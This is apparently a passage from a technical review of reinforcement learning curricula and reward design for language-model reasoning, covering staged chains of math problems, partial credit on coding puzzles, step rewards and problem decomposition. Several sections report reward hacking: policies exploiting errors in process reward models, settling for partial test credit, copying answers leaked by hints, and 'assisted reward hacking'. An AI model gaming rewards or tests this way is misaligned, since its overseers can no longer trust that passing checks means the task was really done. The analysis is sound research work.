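Each stage of the main experiment consisted of 200 updates with Dr. GRPO. Every update used 16 rollouts of one problem or chain, so a stage needed only 200 training examples. The researchers tested the model every 50 updates and started the next stage from the best checkpoint. They raised the limit on answer length from 768 tokens for single problems to 1,536 for chains of four or five.

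They compared this with three ways of spending the same amount of compute without stages. The table shows accuracy by chain length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Even mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
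| Staged, lengths 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only staged training clearly improved accuracy on chains of three or more problems. The percentages for length 5 fit a test set of 336 chains, so the staged model solved 33 of them and the base model solved 12. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model already solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, more than twice as many as before.

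The Qwen model gained the most when it first trained on chains of two problems, which raised its accuracy on them from 39.4% to 56.2%. The accuracy of a Llama model with three billion parameters similarly rose from 13.3% to 35.1%. Some of this improvement may come from getting used to the format of a chained problem, but that can't explain all of it, because the Qwen model already knew the format when it trained on chains of three, and its accuracy on those still rose from 28.6% to 37.8%.

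Motwani and colleagues also tested the models on chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training, with up to 128 attempts per chain. As the number of attempts grew, the score of the model trained on single problems approached the base model's, while the staged model stayed clearly ahead even at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that the staged model learned new skills. But it may instead have become more reliable at chains it could already solve on rare occasions. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.05% to 0.5% raises the chance of solving a chain at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) from 6% to 47%.

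The gains carried over to unchained problems. On AIME 2024, the average score over 32 attempts per problem rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3.2 of the 30 problems. Training on single GSM8K problems gave 6.9%, though apparently with only the first stage's 200 updates. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after training on single problems. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic puzzles but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry puzzles.

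Transfer to other tasks may depend on more than the length of the training problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on synthetic logic problems whose depth and type of rules they could set separately. Training on chains of plain "if-then" rules raised its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4% to only about 52%. Training on rules that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it to 60.1%. The richer problems also helped more at a fixed number of updates, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

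Long chains can be scarce in practice even when short problems aren't. In a four-stage experiment, Motwani and colleagues replaced an equal supply of 100 examples per length with 175 single problems, 100 chains of two, 75 chains of three and 50 chains of four. They trained each stage until it stopped improving and reached 16.1% on chains of four, compared with 16.6% for the equal supply. The uneven supply took about 24% more training tokens. The extra updates all went to the first three stages, and the stage for chains of four took 70 updates instead of 150.

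### What the theorem shows

Motwani and colleagues also prove that, for a task that follows their formula, staged training can replace a cost that grows exponentially with chain length by one that grows polynomially. The proof concerns how noisy an update is when N rollouts determine it. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared size of the average update divided by the variance of the actual one. When the model trains directly on long chains of H problems, this ratio is proportional to

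N · s_H

where s_H is the success rate on the whole chain. The number of rollouts needed for a useful update therefore grows like 1/s_H. If the model gets each of 20 linked problems right half the time, 1/s_H is about a million. Even an update with no noise would achieve very little, as in the puzzle of moves.

In staged training, the model has already mastered the first k − 1 problems when it reaches stage k, so most rollouts reach problem k without a mistake and the reward depends mainly on that problem. The noise is worst near the end of a stage, when failures become rare. To solve the full chain of 20 half the time, the model must get each problem right about 96.6% of the time, which means it fails a given problem about once in 30 rollouts. The number of rollouts needed per update grows only in proportion to H. Rewarding every correct intermediate answer would give the same growth rate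 but would require a checker for each answer.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- At the start, the model gets each problem in the chain right at a rate bounded away from 0 and 1, provided everything before it was right.
- Each σ_j has its own parameters, so training on shorter chains can raise p but not the σ_j of longer ones.
- Training moves to the next length only when the model has mastered the current one, and the model doesn't forget earlier lengths.
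- As the model approaches mastery of a problem, its success rate doesn't become insensitive to the parameters too quickly.

The published accuracies allow a rough check of the second assumption. If training on chains of up to three problems had left σ_4 unchanged, the gains on shorter chains would have raised accuracy on chains of four to 12.9%. The measured accuracy was 15.6%. After training on chains of up to four, the predicted accuracy on chains of five was 10.0% and the measured accuracy was 9.2%. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for this experiment. Forgetting was also limited, probably because every longer chain includes practice on the shorter ones.

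The experiment didn't follow the rule about mastery. Solving five-problem chains half the time would require about 87% accuracy at each position, but when training moved on from chains of two, the model solved the second problem in only about 65% of the cases where it had solved the first. At length 5, the base model needed only about 28 rollouts per success, so the exponential growth in rollouts had barely begun to matter. The experiment therefore supports staging but doesn't test the predicted growth rates. The original abstract of *h1* states that staged training achieves an exponential improvement in the number of samples, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version says only that it "could achieve" one.

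### Why did the even mix fail?

Motwani and colleagues report that the even mix brought no improvement, but in their results accuracy on chains of two fell from 35.1% to 12.7%, even though they kept the best checkpoint of the run. A lack of reward alone would have left the model about where it started, and rewards weren't especially rare. If chains of the same length had all been equally hard, 44% of groups of 16 on chains of five would have contained a success, as would nearly all groups on chains of two.

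The theorem doesn't predict this failure. The same paper calculates that an even mix should take about H times as long as staged training, because at any point only about one update in H trains the length the model is ready to learn. With five lengths, the mix should have been about five times slower, but not harmful.

The result also conflicts with the star-graph result, where an even mix worked. The two experiments differ in several ways, and other studies help rule out some of the possible explanations for the conflict.

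Starting success rates don't explain the difference, since the large graphs began at zero, below the 3.6% for chains of five. Mordig and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word problems that combine up to ten quantities. It began at 4% on the hardest training level, close to the rate for the chains, and reached 94% with both random and easy-to-hard order, so mixing can succeed from a starting rate of about 4% at the top level. But those problems add up many quantities in one step of inference, so they don't require the model to carry one answer into the next problem.

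Large jumps in difficulty are an unlikely cause too. Chain length rose by one problem at a time, whereas the star graphs doubled in both the number and length of their branches. The theory of how learning passes from one length to the next would therefore predict better learning on the chains.

Mixing lengths can also work for chained mathematics problems. *R-Horizon* trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only the last answer, as in *h1*. The model's average accuracy on four sets of chained problems was 20.1% before training and 21.3% after training on single problems. Training on an even mix of lengths 1 to 4 raised it to 43.1%, and training only on chains of four raised it to 43.2%. But the model was much stronger than the one in *h1*, and *R-Horizon* kept only chains that the model should have solved more than 25% of the time if its errors were independent. Answers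 could also run to 40,000 tokens, which left far more room for reasoning and corrections. The results don't show which of these differences made mixing work.

The training budget is harder to rule out. The mixed run had the same total compute as the staged one, or roughly 200 updates per length if each update used similar compute. The star-graph runs lasted up to 1,000 updates on at most four kinds of graph, though the number of graphs per update also matters. A small budget could explain slow progress, but not a drop in accuracy.

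The decline might come from instability. Each update in *h1* used a single problem, so consecutive updates in the mixed run could push the model in very different directions. The staged run also used one problem per update and still improved, so this can't be the whole cause, but it may do more damage when the problem lengths keep changing. The limit on answer length might also have affected the mixed run differently from the staged one. The results table gives one figure per method and doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, so the decline could also be due to a single unlucky run. Repeating the mixed run several times with more problems per update would test most of these explanations.

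Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of staging and mixing on a single task. Their model had to decide which of four statements follows from a set of rules, where a rule can combine several conditions with "and". They ran each method three times at each proof depth and measured how many updates the model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of updates grew as a power of the proof depth.

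| Training problems | Growth in updates | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth increases in stages | D^1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Even mix of all depths | D^1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Deepest problems only | D^2.36 | 5.1 times |

Here the even mix worked but needed more training than staging, which is the same direction as the calculation in *h1*. Training on only the deepest problems also worked, and the amount of training needed grew polynomially with depth over the depths tested. The multiple-choice format makes the task less suitable for testing the zero-reward barrier, because guessing is right a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that staging helps because long written reasoning appears at a similar point in training for every depth. With the other two methods, it appeared later and less predictably as problems got deeper.

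Training on one range of depths also generalized only partly to deeper problems. With the richest set of rules and training problems spread evenly across depths, the accuracy of the two models trained to the greatest depths fell to chance at about three times their training depth. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that gradually increasing how far a model must look ahead extends the depth of reasoning it can do without writing out the steps, but, as the title indicates, only up to a limit.

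Results from supervised training also suggest that no single order is best. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order works better depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. Ding and Ye trained a model in stages on arithmetic problems of increasing length, but drew half of each stage's examples at random from all lengths. This reached 39.0%, compared with 35.0% for strict stages and 35.3% for random order. A schedule that adjusted the mix according to how much each level helped the others reached 42.8%.

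## Giving partial credit before demanding a full solution

Chaining works only when the model can already solve the short problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept the hard problem whole and split the reward instead. They trained a model on programming puzzles that it had never solved. At first it earned credit for each test its program passed, and later only for passing all of them. After hundreds of updates with very few successes, its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

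### Puzzles in a new language

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark that tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it couldn't carry out before. Part of DELTA adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, such as BRBRRR (B for blue, R for red). A puller removes the first symbol and routes the robot according to that symbol's colour, and a painter adds a symbol to the end of the tape. The factory accepts robots that reach the exit and rejects those that hit a dead end or circle forever.

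Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a small text language of their own and wrote new puzzles. They argue that these puzzles cannot have appeared in any model's pre-training data, because solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites. They also argue that building with only two kinds of part requires unusual strategies. The underlying idea is less new, since a network of pullers works like a finite-state machine, a textbook device that tracks how much of a pattern has appeared so far.

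The main experiments use the HAS family of problems, where the factory must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as BRRR. In one published failed attempt, the base model planned a finite-state machine, but its program left out the keyword that declares a puller and rejected the robot at the first wrong symbol instead of looking for the pattern again. It would reject BRBRRR at the second B, where the pattern begins. The trained model's program treats that B as a possible new start and accepts the tape. In this example at least, the base model already knew the general method but lacked the syntax and the handling of restarts.

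The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved no HAS puzzle in 128 attempts (a pass@128 of 0%). If that means 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, even after 12,800 failures. HAS is not hard for every model, and Sun and colleagues class it as easy based on the average score of four well-known models, none of which could solve the benchmark's hardest families in 2025.

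### From some tests to all tests

Each GRPO update used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 programs. Training had no KL penalty, so a puzzle had no effect on the model if all 16 of its rollouts failed.

| Reward | What happened | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing, from the start | No progress | 0% |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 updates | Under 1% |
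| Switch to all tests or nothing | Plateau of about 450 updates | Under 1% |
| Same reward, continued | Sudden rise | Nearly 100% |

The paper is inconsistent about how far the first phase got, putting the share of fully correct programs below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. At 0.01%, a fully correct program would appear about once in 13 updates, while at 1% nearly eight would appear in every update. Either way, partial credit alone didn't solve the puzzles, but it seems to have made full solutions just common enough for the strict reward to be useful.

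A sudden rise is plausible because successes make further successes more likely. If all puzzles were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success 1.6% of the time at a success rate of 0.1%, 15% of the time at a rate of 1%, and 56% of the time at a rate of 5%. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a name researchers also gave to the plateaus in the puzzle of moves. The plateau alone took more than a day on 16 H100 processors, at the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 updates.

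The researchers saw the same result with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the Qwen model on REGEX, a family where the tape must match a more general pattern. Although the base model already solved REGEX puzzles occasionally, a warm-up of 100 updates with partial credit made learning faster and steadier. But when training continued after the model had mastered REGEX, performance eventually collapsed.

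Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau on HAS. Putting up to three past successful programs back into a puzzle's group made the rise start earlier, though the model then converged more slowly. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue its answer did the same, but made training less stable.

### Where the warm-up failed

Partial credit did not help with PREPEND, where the factory must put symbols such as BR at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed them all. The rules of the game may explain why. Painters add symbols only at the end, so the program has to paint a marker, paint BR after it, and then move the original symbols to the back one by one until the marker reaches the front. A program that just paints BR at the end is right for an empty tape or one like BRBR, but for almost no others. It can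 earn some credit without painting a marker or moving any symbols, both of which a full solution needs.

Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up on HAS, but, as on the star graphs, they had to exercise the skill that the target needs. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but the model mastered HAS after REGEX and stayed at a low success rate after COMPR. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, while COMPR involves checking whether the tape, read as a binary number, is large enough.

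### What carried over to other problems

The researchers studied transfer with BouncingSim, another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a program that predicts the positions of balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained the Qwen model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The base model already solved some of these problems, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Success on the training problems still jumped to about 70% around update 200, so a sudden rise doesn't require a partial-credit phase.

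| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same kinds as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of trained kinds | 60–70% |
| Special cases, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues think these problems became solvable because merging two pieces of simulation code doesn't require inventing a new method. Periodic paths require a different kind of insight, which the model didn't gain from training on ordinary motion. These results show how far skills learned by reinforcement learning can transfer, but the experiments didn't test whether skills learned through the two-phase recipe transfer equally well.

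### Why tests can guide a model that never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh tried step rewards on star graphs, but these rewards are zero unless some sampled continuation reaches a correct answer. A test suite can provide partial credit even when every program fails, because a program that passes six tests can score higher than one that passes five.

GRPO turns even a small difference in the number of tests passed into a strong signal. If fifteen programs pass five tests and one passes six, the best program gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only full solution in the group. This makes learning possible when no program passes every test, but the update is just as strong when the best program passed the extra test by luck.

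Tests also save tokens because they don't require sampling continuations. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. The step reward based on them beat standard GRPO with the same number of updates, but ended 14.3 points lower when both methods could generate the same number of tokens.

### When partial credit misleads

The main objection to partial credit is that a program can pass more tests without getting closer to a solution. On HAS, for example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on 3,521 ordinary programming problems, with 768 GRPO updates per run. The table gives the results on 403 new problems.

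| Base model | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning for the first model but brought no lasting gain. A two-phase version like Sun's, with 256 updates on partial credit and the rest on the strict reward, reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the strict reward throughout. Partial credit didn't make a new set of problems solvable either. With the first model, the two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training problems, and each reward did better on about half of them.

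To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed and measured how one update changed the probability of a known correct solution. With partial credit, the probability barely changed. They then had a language model sort the failed programs into near misses and dead ends, such as programs built on the wrong algorithm. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. One dead end multiplied all the numbers in a grid and divided the product by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers grew too large.

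The update reinforced at least one dead end and discouraged at least one near miss on 57.4% of the 392 problems. That figure fell as low as 21.5% when a different judge sorted the attempts under different instructions. The share of problems where a dead end scored best was more stable, between 28.8% and 37.4%.

These results are consistent with the success on HAS. All HAS puzzles share one method, so a rare solution to one helps with the other 741 in the training set. Ordinary programming problems need many different algorithms, and the models could already earn full rewards on a large part of them. Partial credit may also be more useful when the model's main weakness is the syntax of a new language, because a program that runs will usually pass more tests than one that doesn't. The evidence for the two-phase recipe is therefore strongest when full rewards are absent and the problems are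 very similar.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Reinforcement learning agents have long gamed partial rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

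*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simple numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns 3 points for each move toward the goal, one move forward and one back give it a net gain of 1 point, so it can score more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules this out. It starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state that can express how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

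F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards, or 1 if there is none. In Klassen's example, let the potential rise by 3 with each step toward the goal. A move back then loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and the round trip costs 2 points overall. More generally, the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this for every task.

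Bonuses with this guarantee have no effect in GRPO, which scores each rollout as a whole. Without discounting, the potential must be zero once the attempt is over, so the bonuses along a rollout add up to −Φ(start). Every rollout for the same problem gets that same total, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. A group in which every rollout fails therefore still provides no training signal. Such bonuses can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately, as VinePPO does. VinePPO's step scores have this form, with the estimated success rate as the potential.

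The share of tests passed is a different kind of reward, because the model keeps it at the end. A perfect program still earns the most, but a model that can't write one reliably may earn more on average by settling for partial credit. A program that always passes 84% of the tests earns 0.84, while an approach that passes all of them half the time and none the other half averages 0.5, even though only the second approach solves the problem. Switching to the strict reward, as in Sun's recipe, removes that incentive, but this helps only if the first phase hasn't already made the riskier approach too rare.

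### Step scores only when every attempt fails

Mathematics problems rarely come with a test suite. A common substitute is a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each reasoning step. These scores can be wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this risk by using step scores only when all rollouts in a group fail. If a group has both successes and failures, it uses ordinary GRPO.

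In an all-fail group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

It then subtracts the group average from each sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in step j. A step therefore gets credit for its own quality and for good steps that follow it.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The averages below, over six benchmarks, follow from their published scores.

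| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, all-fail groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups made the largest difference, raising the product version from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's finer credit for each step added about one more point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 absolute points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the seven-billion-parameter model. More than two thirds of the smaller model's total gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where it solved about ten more questions out of 83.

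The researchers also prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if all the sums c_j for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so the policy gains nothing from tricks that do only this. The proof doesn't cover a trick that raises every step score, because the sums then rise more for answers with more steps. Suppose two failed answers, one with four steps and one with eight, get 0.5 for every step. Their first steps receive sums of 2 and 4, so the longer answer's first step is rated higher even though it is no better.

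In the reward-hacking tests, VeriGate reduced gaming but made little progress on the hardest problems. A model trained only on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training, but 0.03 on an independent one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement depended less on which model did the scoring. But only 1.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 1.7% for the other model.

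## Turning one hard problem into checkable subproblems

VeriGate depends on a trained model to score each reasoning step, and those scores can be wrong. If a step is instead posed as a question with a known answer, a program can check it as it would a final answer. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to give partial credit on competition mathematics. Its method, Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), turns a worked solution into a series of questions, so the model can earn credit for the early ones even if it never gets the last one right.

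### How SCRL splits and scores a problem

SCRL starts with a hard problem and a complete reference solution. Before training, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns the solution's main intermediate results into questions of increasing difficulty. The main experiments use four questions per problem, the last of which is the original problem. Each question must make sense on its own and have a single number or formula as its answer.

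During training, the model sees all four questions in one prompt and answers them in order in a single rollout, with each answer in its own marked block. A program checks every answer, but an answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are also right. If only the third answer is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

The algorithm then applies GRPO's advantage formula to each question separately. It compares a rollout's reward on question 2 only with the other rollouts' rewards on question 2, and the resulting advantage affects only the text in that block.

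A simple invented problem with three questions shows the effect:

1. How many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by 4? (150)
2. How many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by both 4 and 6? (50)
3. How many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by 4 or 6, or both? (200)

Suppose four rollouts go as follows.

| Rollout | Answers | Rewards | Advantage on 1 | Advantage on 2 | Advantage on 3 |
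|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150, 50, 250 | 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| B | 150, 25, 225 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C | 150, 25, 225 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D | 149, 50, 199 | 0, 0, 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Rollout A does not subtract the numbers it counted twice. B and C count multiples of 24 instead of 12, and D miscounts the multiples of 4. No final answer is right, so a reward for the final answer alone would provide no learning signal. With SCRL, the update reinforces the way A found the overlap and discourages the mistake in B and C. It also discourages D's correct second answer, because D had already failed the first question.

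The model answers the questions in only half of the rollouts for each problem. In the other half, it attempts the undivided problem under ordinary GRPO, because it will be tested on problems in that form. The experiments used groups of eight rollouts, so the model answered the questions in four of them, as in the example.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the learning signal from the questions stays above a fixed level, no matter how rarely the model solves the undivided problem. They assume that the model solves each earlier question sometimes but not almost always. For example, if it solves the first question 30% of the time, 75% of groups of four attempts contain both a success and a failure. The proof uses only the signal from the first question, so it shows that the model keeps receiving updates, but not that those updates bring it closer to solving the original problem.

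### Where SCRL's gains come from

The researchers trained three models on 1,024 hard competition problems for 300 updates. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.0% with SCRL and 30.9% with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.3% with SCRL and 36.4% with GRPO, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 16.4% and 15.7%, respectively. The second-best method on both Qwen models was QuestA, which gives the model part of the solution. It averaged 32.0% on the smaller Qwen model and 36.8% on the larger one.

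SCRL's rollouts were about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. More varied tests with the four-billion-parameter model help explain the gain. These averages cover five of the benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 hard problems | 40.3% |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2% |
| GRPO on the subproblems as separate questions | 41.7% |
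| Questions in one prompt, reward for the final answer only | 43.9% |
| Questions in one prompt, each rewarded regardless of earlier mistakes | 41.9% |
| Full SCRL | 44.2% |

Showing the model the questions and rewarding only its final answer produced nearly all of the gain. Rewarding each question separately added only 0.3 points, as the score rose on AIME 2024 and fell on AMC. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these separate rewards are effective, but the difference is too small to show that without repeated runs. Separate rewards even hurt performance when the model could earn them after an earlier mistake.

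The questions therefore seem to work mainly as hints that make the final answer easier to reach. Training on them separately helped much less, perhaps because the model never had to use one result to find the next. Using more questions also helped, raising the average from 41.8% with two to 42.8% with three and 44.2% with four.

### How much the questions give away

SCRL's instructions require each question to build on the earlier ones but also be complete on its own, so a later question often has to state an earlier result, which gives away the earlier question's answer.

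In the paper's worked example, a ball starts at a corner of an equilateral triangle and bounces off the sides. The problem is to find how many launch directions bring it back to a corner for the first time after exactly 2,009 bounces. In the first question, the model must find a formula that gives the number of bounces from two coordinates, a and b. The second question provides that formula, 2(a + b) − 3, and the model must find how many pairs of coordinates fit. The third question provides that number, 1,007, and includes the fact that pairs with a common factor must be excluded. To solve the original problem, the model then only has to count the excluded pairs and subtract them from 1,007.

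The SCRL model answered the first question with the formula and a vague justification. But the formula is wrong for that question's coordinates, which place the corner 5a across and (5√3/2)b up. The correct formula for those coordinates is 2a + b − 3. The model probably copied the expected answer from the second question. On the third question, it made two counting errors that cancelled out and then reached the correct final answer, 502.

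The GRPO model answered 6, but it was given only the undivided problem, so this comparison mostly shows the effect of the hints in the prompt. The benchmark scores are better evidence of learning because the benchmarks contain no such hints.

### Learning to split without a worked solution

SCRL requires a full solution for every training problem, which may not be available for the hardest ones. It doesn't require a strong model to turn those solutions into questions. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the questions from the same solutions, the average was still 43.0%.

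Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, present A2D, a method that needs only final answers and no stronger teacher. A2D first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write sub-questions. The model earns a reward if its output has the right format and a solver given the sub-questions answers the original problem correctly at least once in several attempts.

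A second copy of the model then trains on the undivided problems with GRPO. When too few of its attempts at a problem succeed, it also tries that problem with the sub-questions in the prompt. The algorithm selects some of the correct solutions and trains the model to produce them without the sub-questions.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 26.5% with A2D and 23.4% with GRPO. Doubling GRPO's rollouts from 32 to 64 per problem gave 23.2%, so more sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. More than half of the improvement came from two AIME contests with 30 problems each. On three other models, A2D gained 0.7 to 1.2 points.

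Unlike SCRL's questions, A2D's sub-questions have no answers to check, and they can be very vague. In one published example, the problem is to find how many students belong to both a mathematics club and a science club, and the sub-questions only suggest using set theory and setting up equations. A second pass with a generic hint in their place would show whether the sub-questions' content matters.

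The reward also affects how much of the solution the sub-questions reveal. In one variant, Chen and colleagues dropped the format requirement and rewarded the solver's accuracy on single attempts. For the problem about the clubs, the model then wrote a complete solution, including the answer, instead of a sub-question. Rewarding a model for helping a solver can therefore teach it to solve the problem itself. The standard version's output contained none of the usual phrases that announce an answer, but checking for those phrases wouldn't catch a hint that reveals the key step.

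For programming, *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) requires tests only of the whole program. One copy of a model plans a set of functions, and another writes several versions of each. Ordinary software then combines the versions into complete programs and tests them.

Suppose a program needs three functions and each version of a function has a 10% chance of being right. Eight complete programs, written separately, have about a 0.8% chance of including a correct one. Eight versions of each function require a similar amount of generated code but can be combined into 512 programs, which have an 18% chance of including a correct one. This assumes that the versions are independent and that correct ones always fit together.

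DecompRL assigns credit to each version of a function without testing it separately. It compares the overall score of all tested combinations with the score of those that leave that version out. A version gets a high advantage if the successful programs depend on it.

With Qwen 2.5 7B on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this approach outperformed GRPO only with a large token budget. At 10,000 generated tokens per problem, DecompRL solved 25% of the problems and GRPO 32%. At 100,000 tokens, DecompRL solved 44% and GRPO 40%.

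Testing so many programs also takes a lot of computing time. Generating 512 candidates took about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, but the total computing time fell only from 14,000 to 11,900 seconds, because most of that time was spent running the programs. Decugis and colleagues recommend ordinary reinforcement learning when the base model is already strong. They see DecompRL as a way to find first solutions to hard problems, and another model could then learn from those solutions.

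### Testing whether a split helps

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, use strong teacher models to split problems, but they keep a split only if it helps a weaker model. Their method works in several steps:

1. Teachers attempt a hard problem until one reaches the known answer.
2. A teacher writes up to three easier subproblems with worked solutions.
3. Student models try the original problem again with those solutions as examples. If none improves, the teacher gets up to three more chances to find a useful split.
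4. The method splits the subproblems in the same way, up to three levels deep.
5. Teachers write harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combine them into new problems with the same structure as the original.
6. The training set keeps new problems that the target model solves in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct answer within the length limit.

The model therefore trains on new problems built from the parts. It doesn't answer the original subproblems during training, as it does in SCRL.

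The test in step 3 is easy to pass by chance because it uses only eight attempts. Even if the examples were useless, a student with a true success rate of 2% would have a 15% chance of appearing to improve from zero. With four proposed splits, the chance that at least one passes this way rises to 48%. The final check in step 6 controls the difficulty of the new problems, but it doesn't show that the original split was useful.

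Training on these problems raised the average score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 61.2% to 69.8% on eight mathematics benchmarks. Training on existing problems of suitable difficulty, without any splitting, raised it to 67.0%, about two thirds as large a gain. Training on new problems that teachers wrote directly from the hard ones raised it to 66.8%.

Another part of the gain may come from reaching answers in fewer tokens. Lu and colleagues limited answers to about 16,000 tokens in training and in the main tests. When they allowed 32,000 tokens in the tests, the advantage over the untrained model shrank to 1.5 points, though it was still 10.9 points on a set of 47 harder contest problems.

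In a separate experiment, the researchers took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt, even though all its answers had finished within the limit. Adding one easier subproblem and its solution to the prompt raised the success rate from 0% to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of the problems at least once.

A judge model checked that the examples didn't explicitly reveal the original solutions. But a teacher wrote each example from the original problem's solution, so the example could still show the model which technique to use. The model may already have been able to carry out many of these techniques but not to recognise when they applied. An unrelated worked example would be a useful control.

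### Whether the help carries over to the undivided problem

Hints can raise rewards during training without teaching a model to solve problems alone. *SocraticPO* (2026), which trains a model with a teacher's guidance, calls this assisted reward hacking. The method gives less reward for a correct answer the model reaches only after help than for one it reaches alone.

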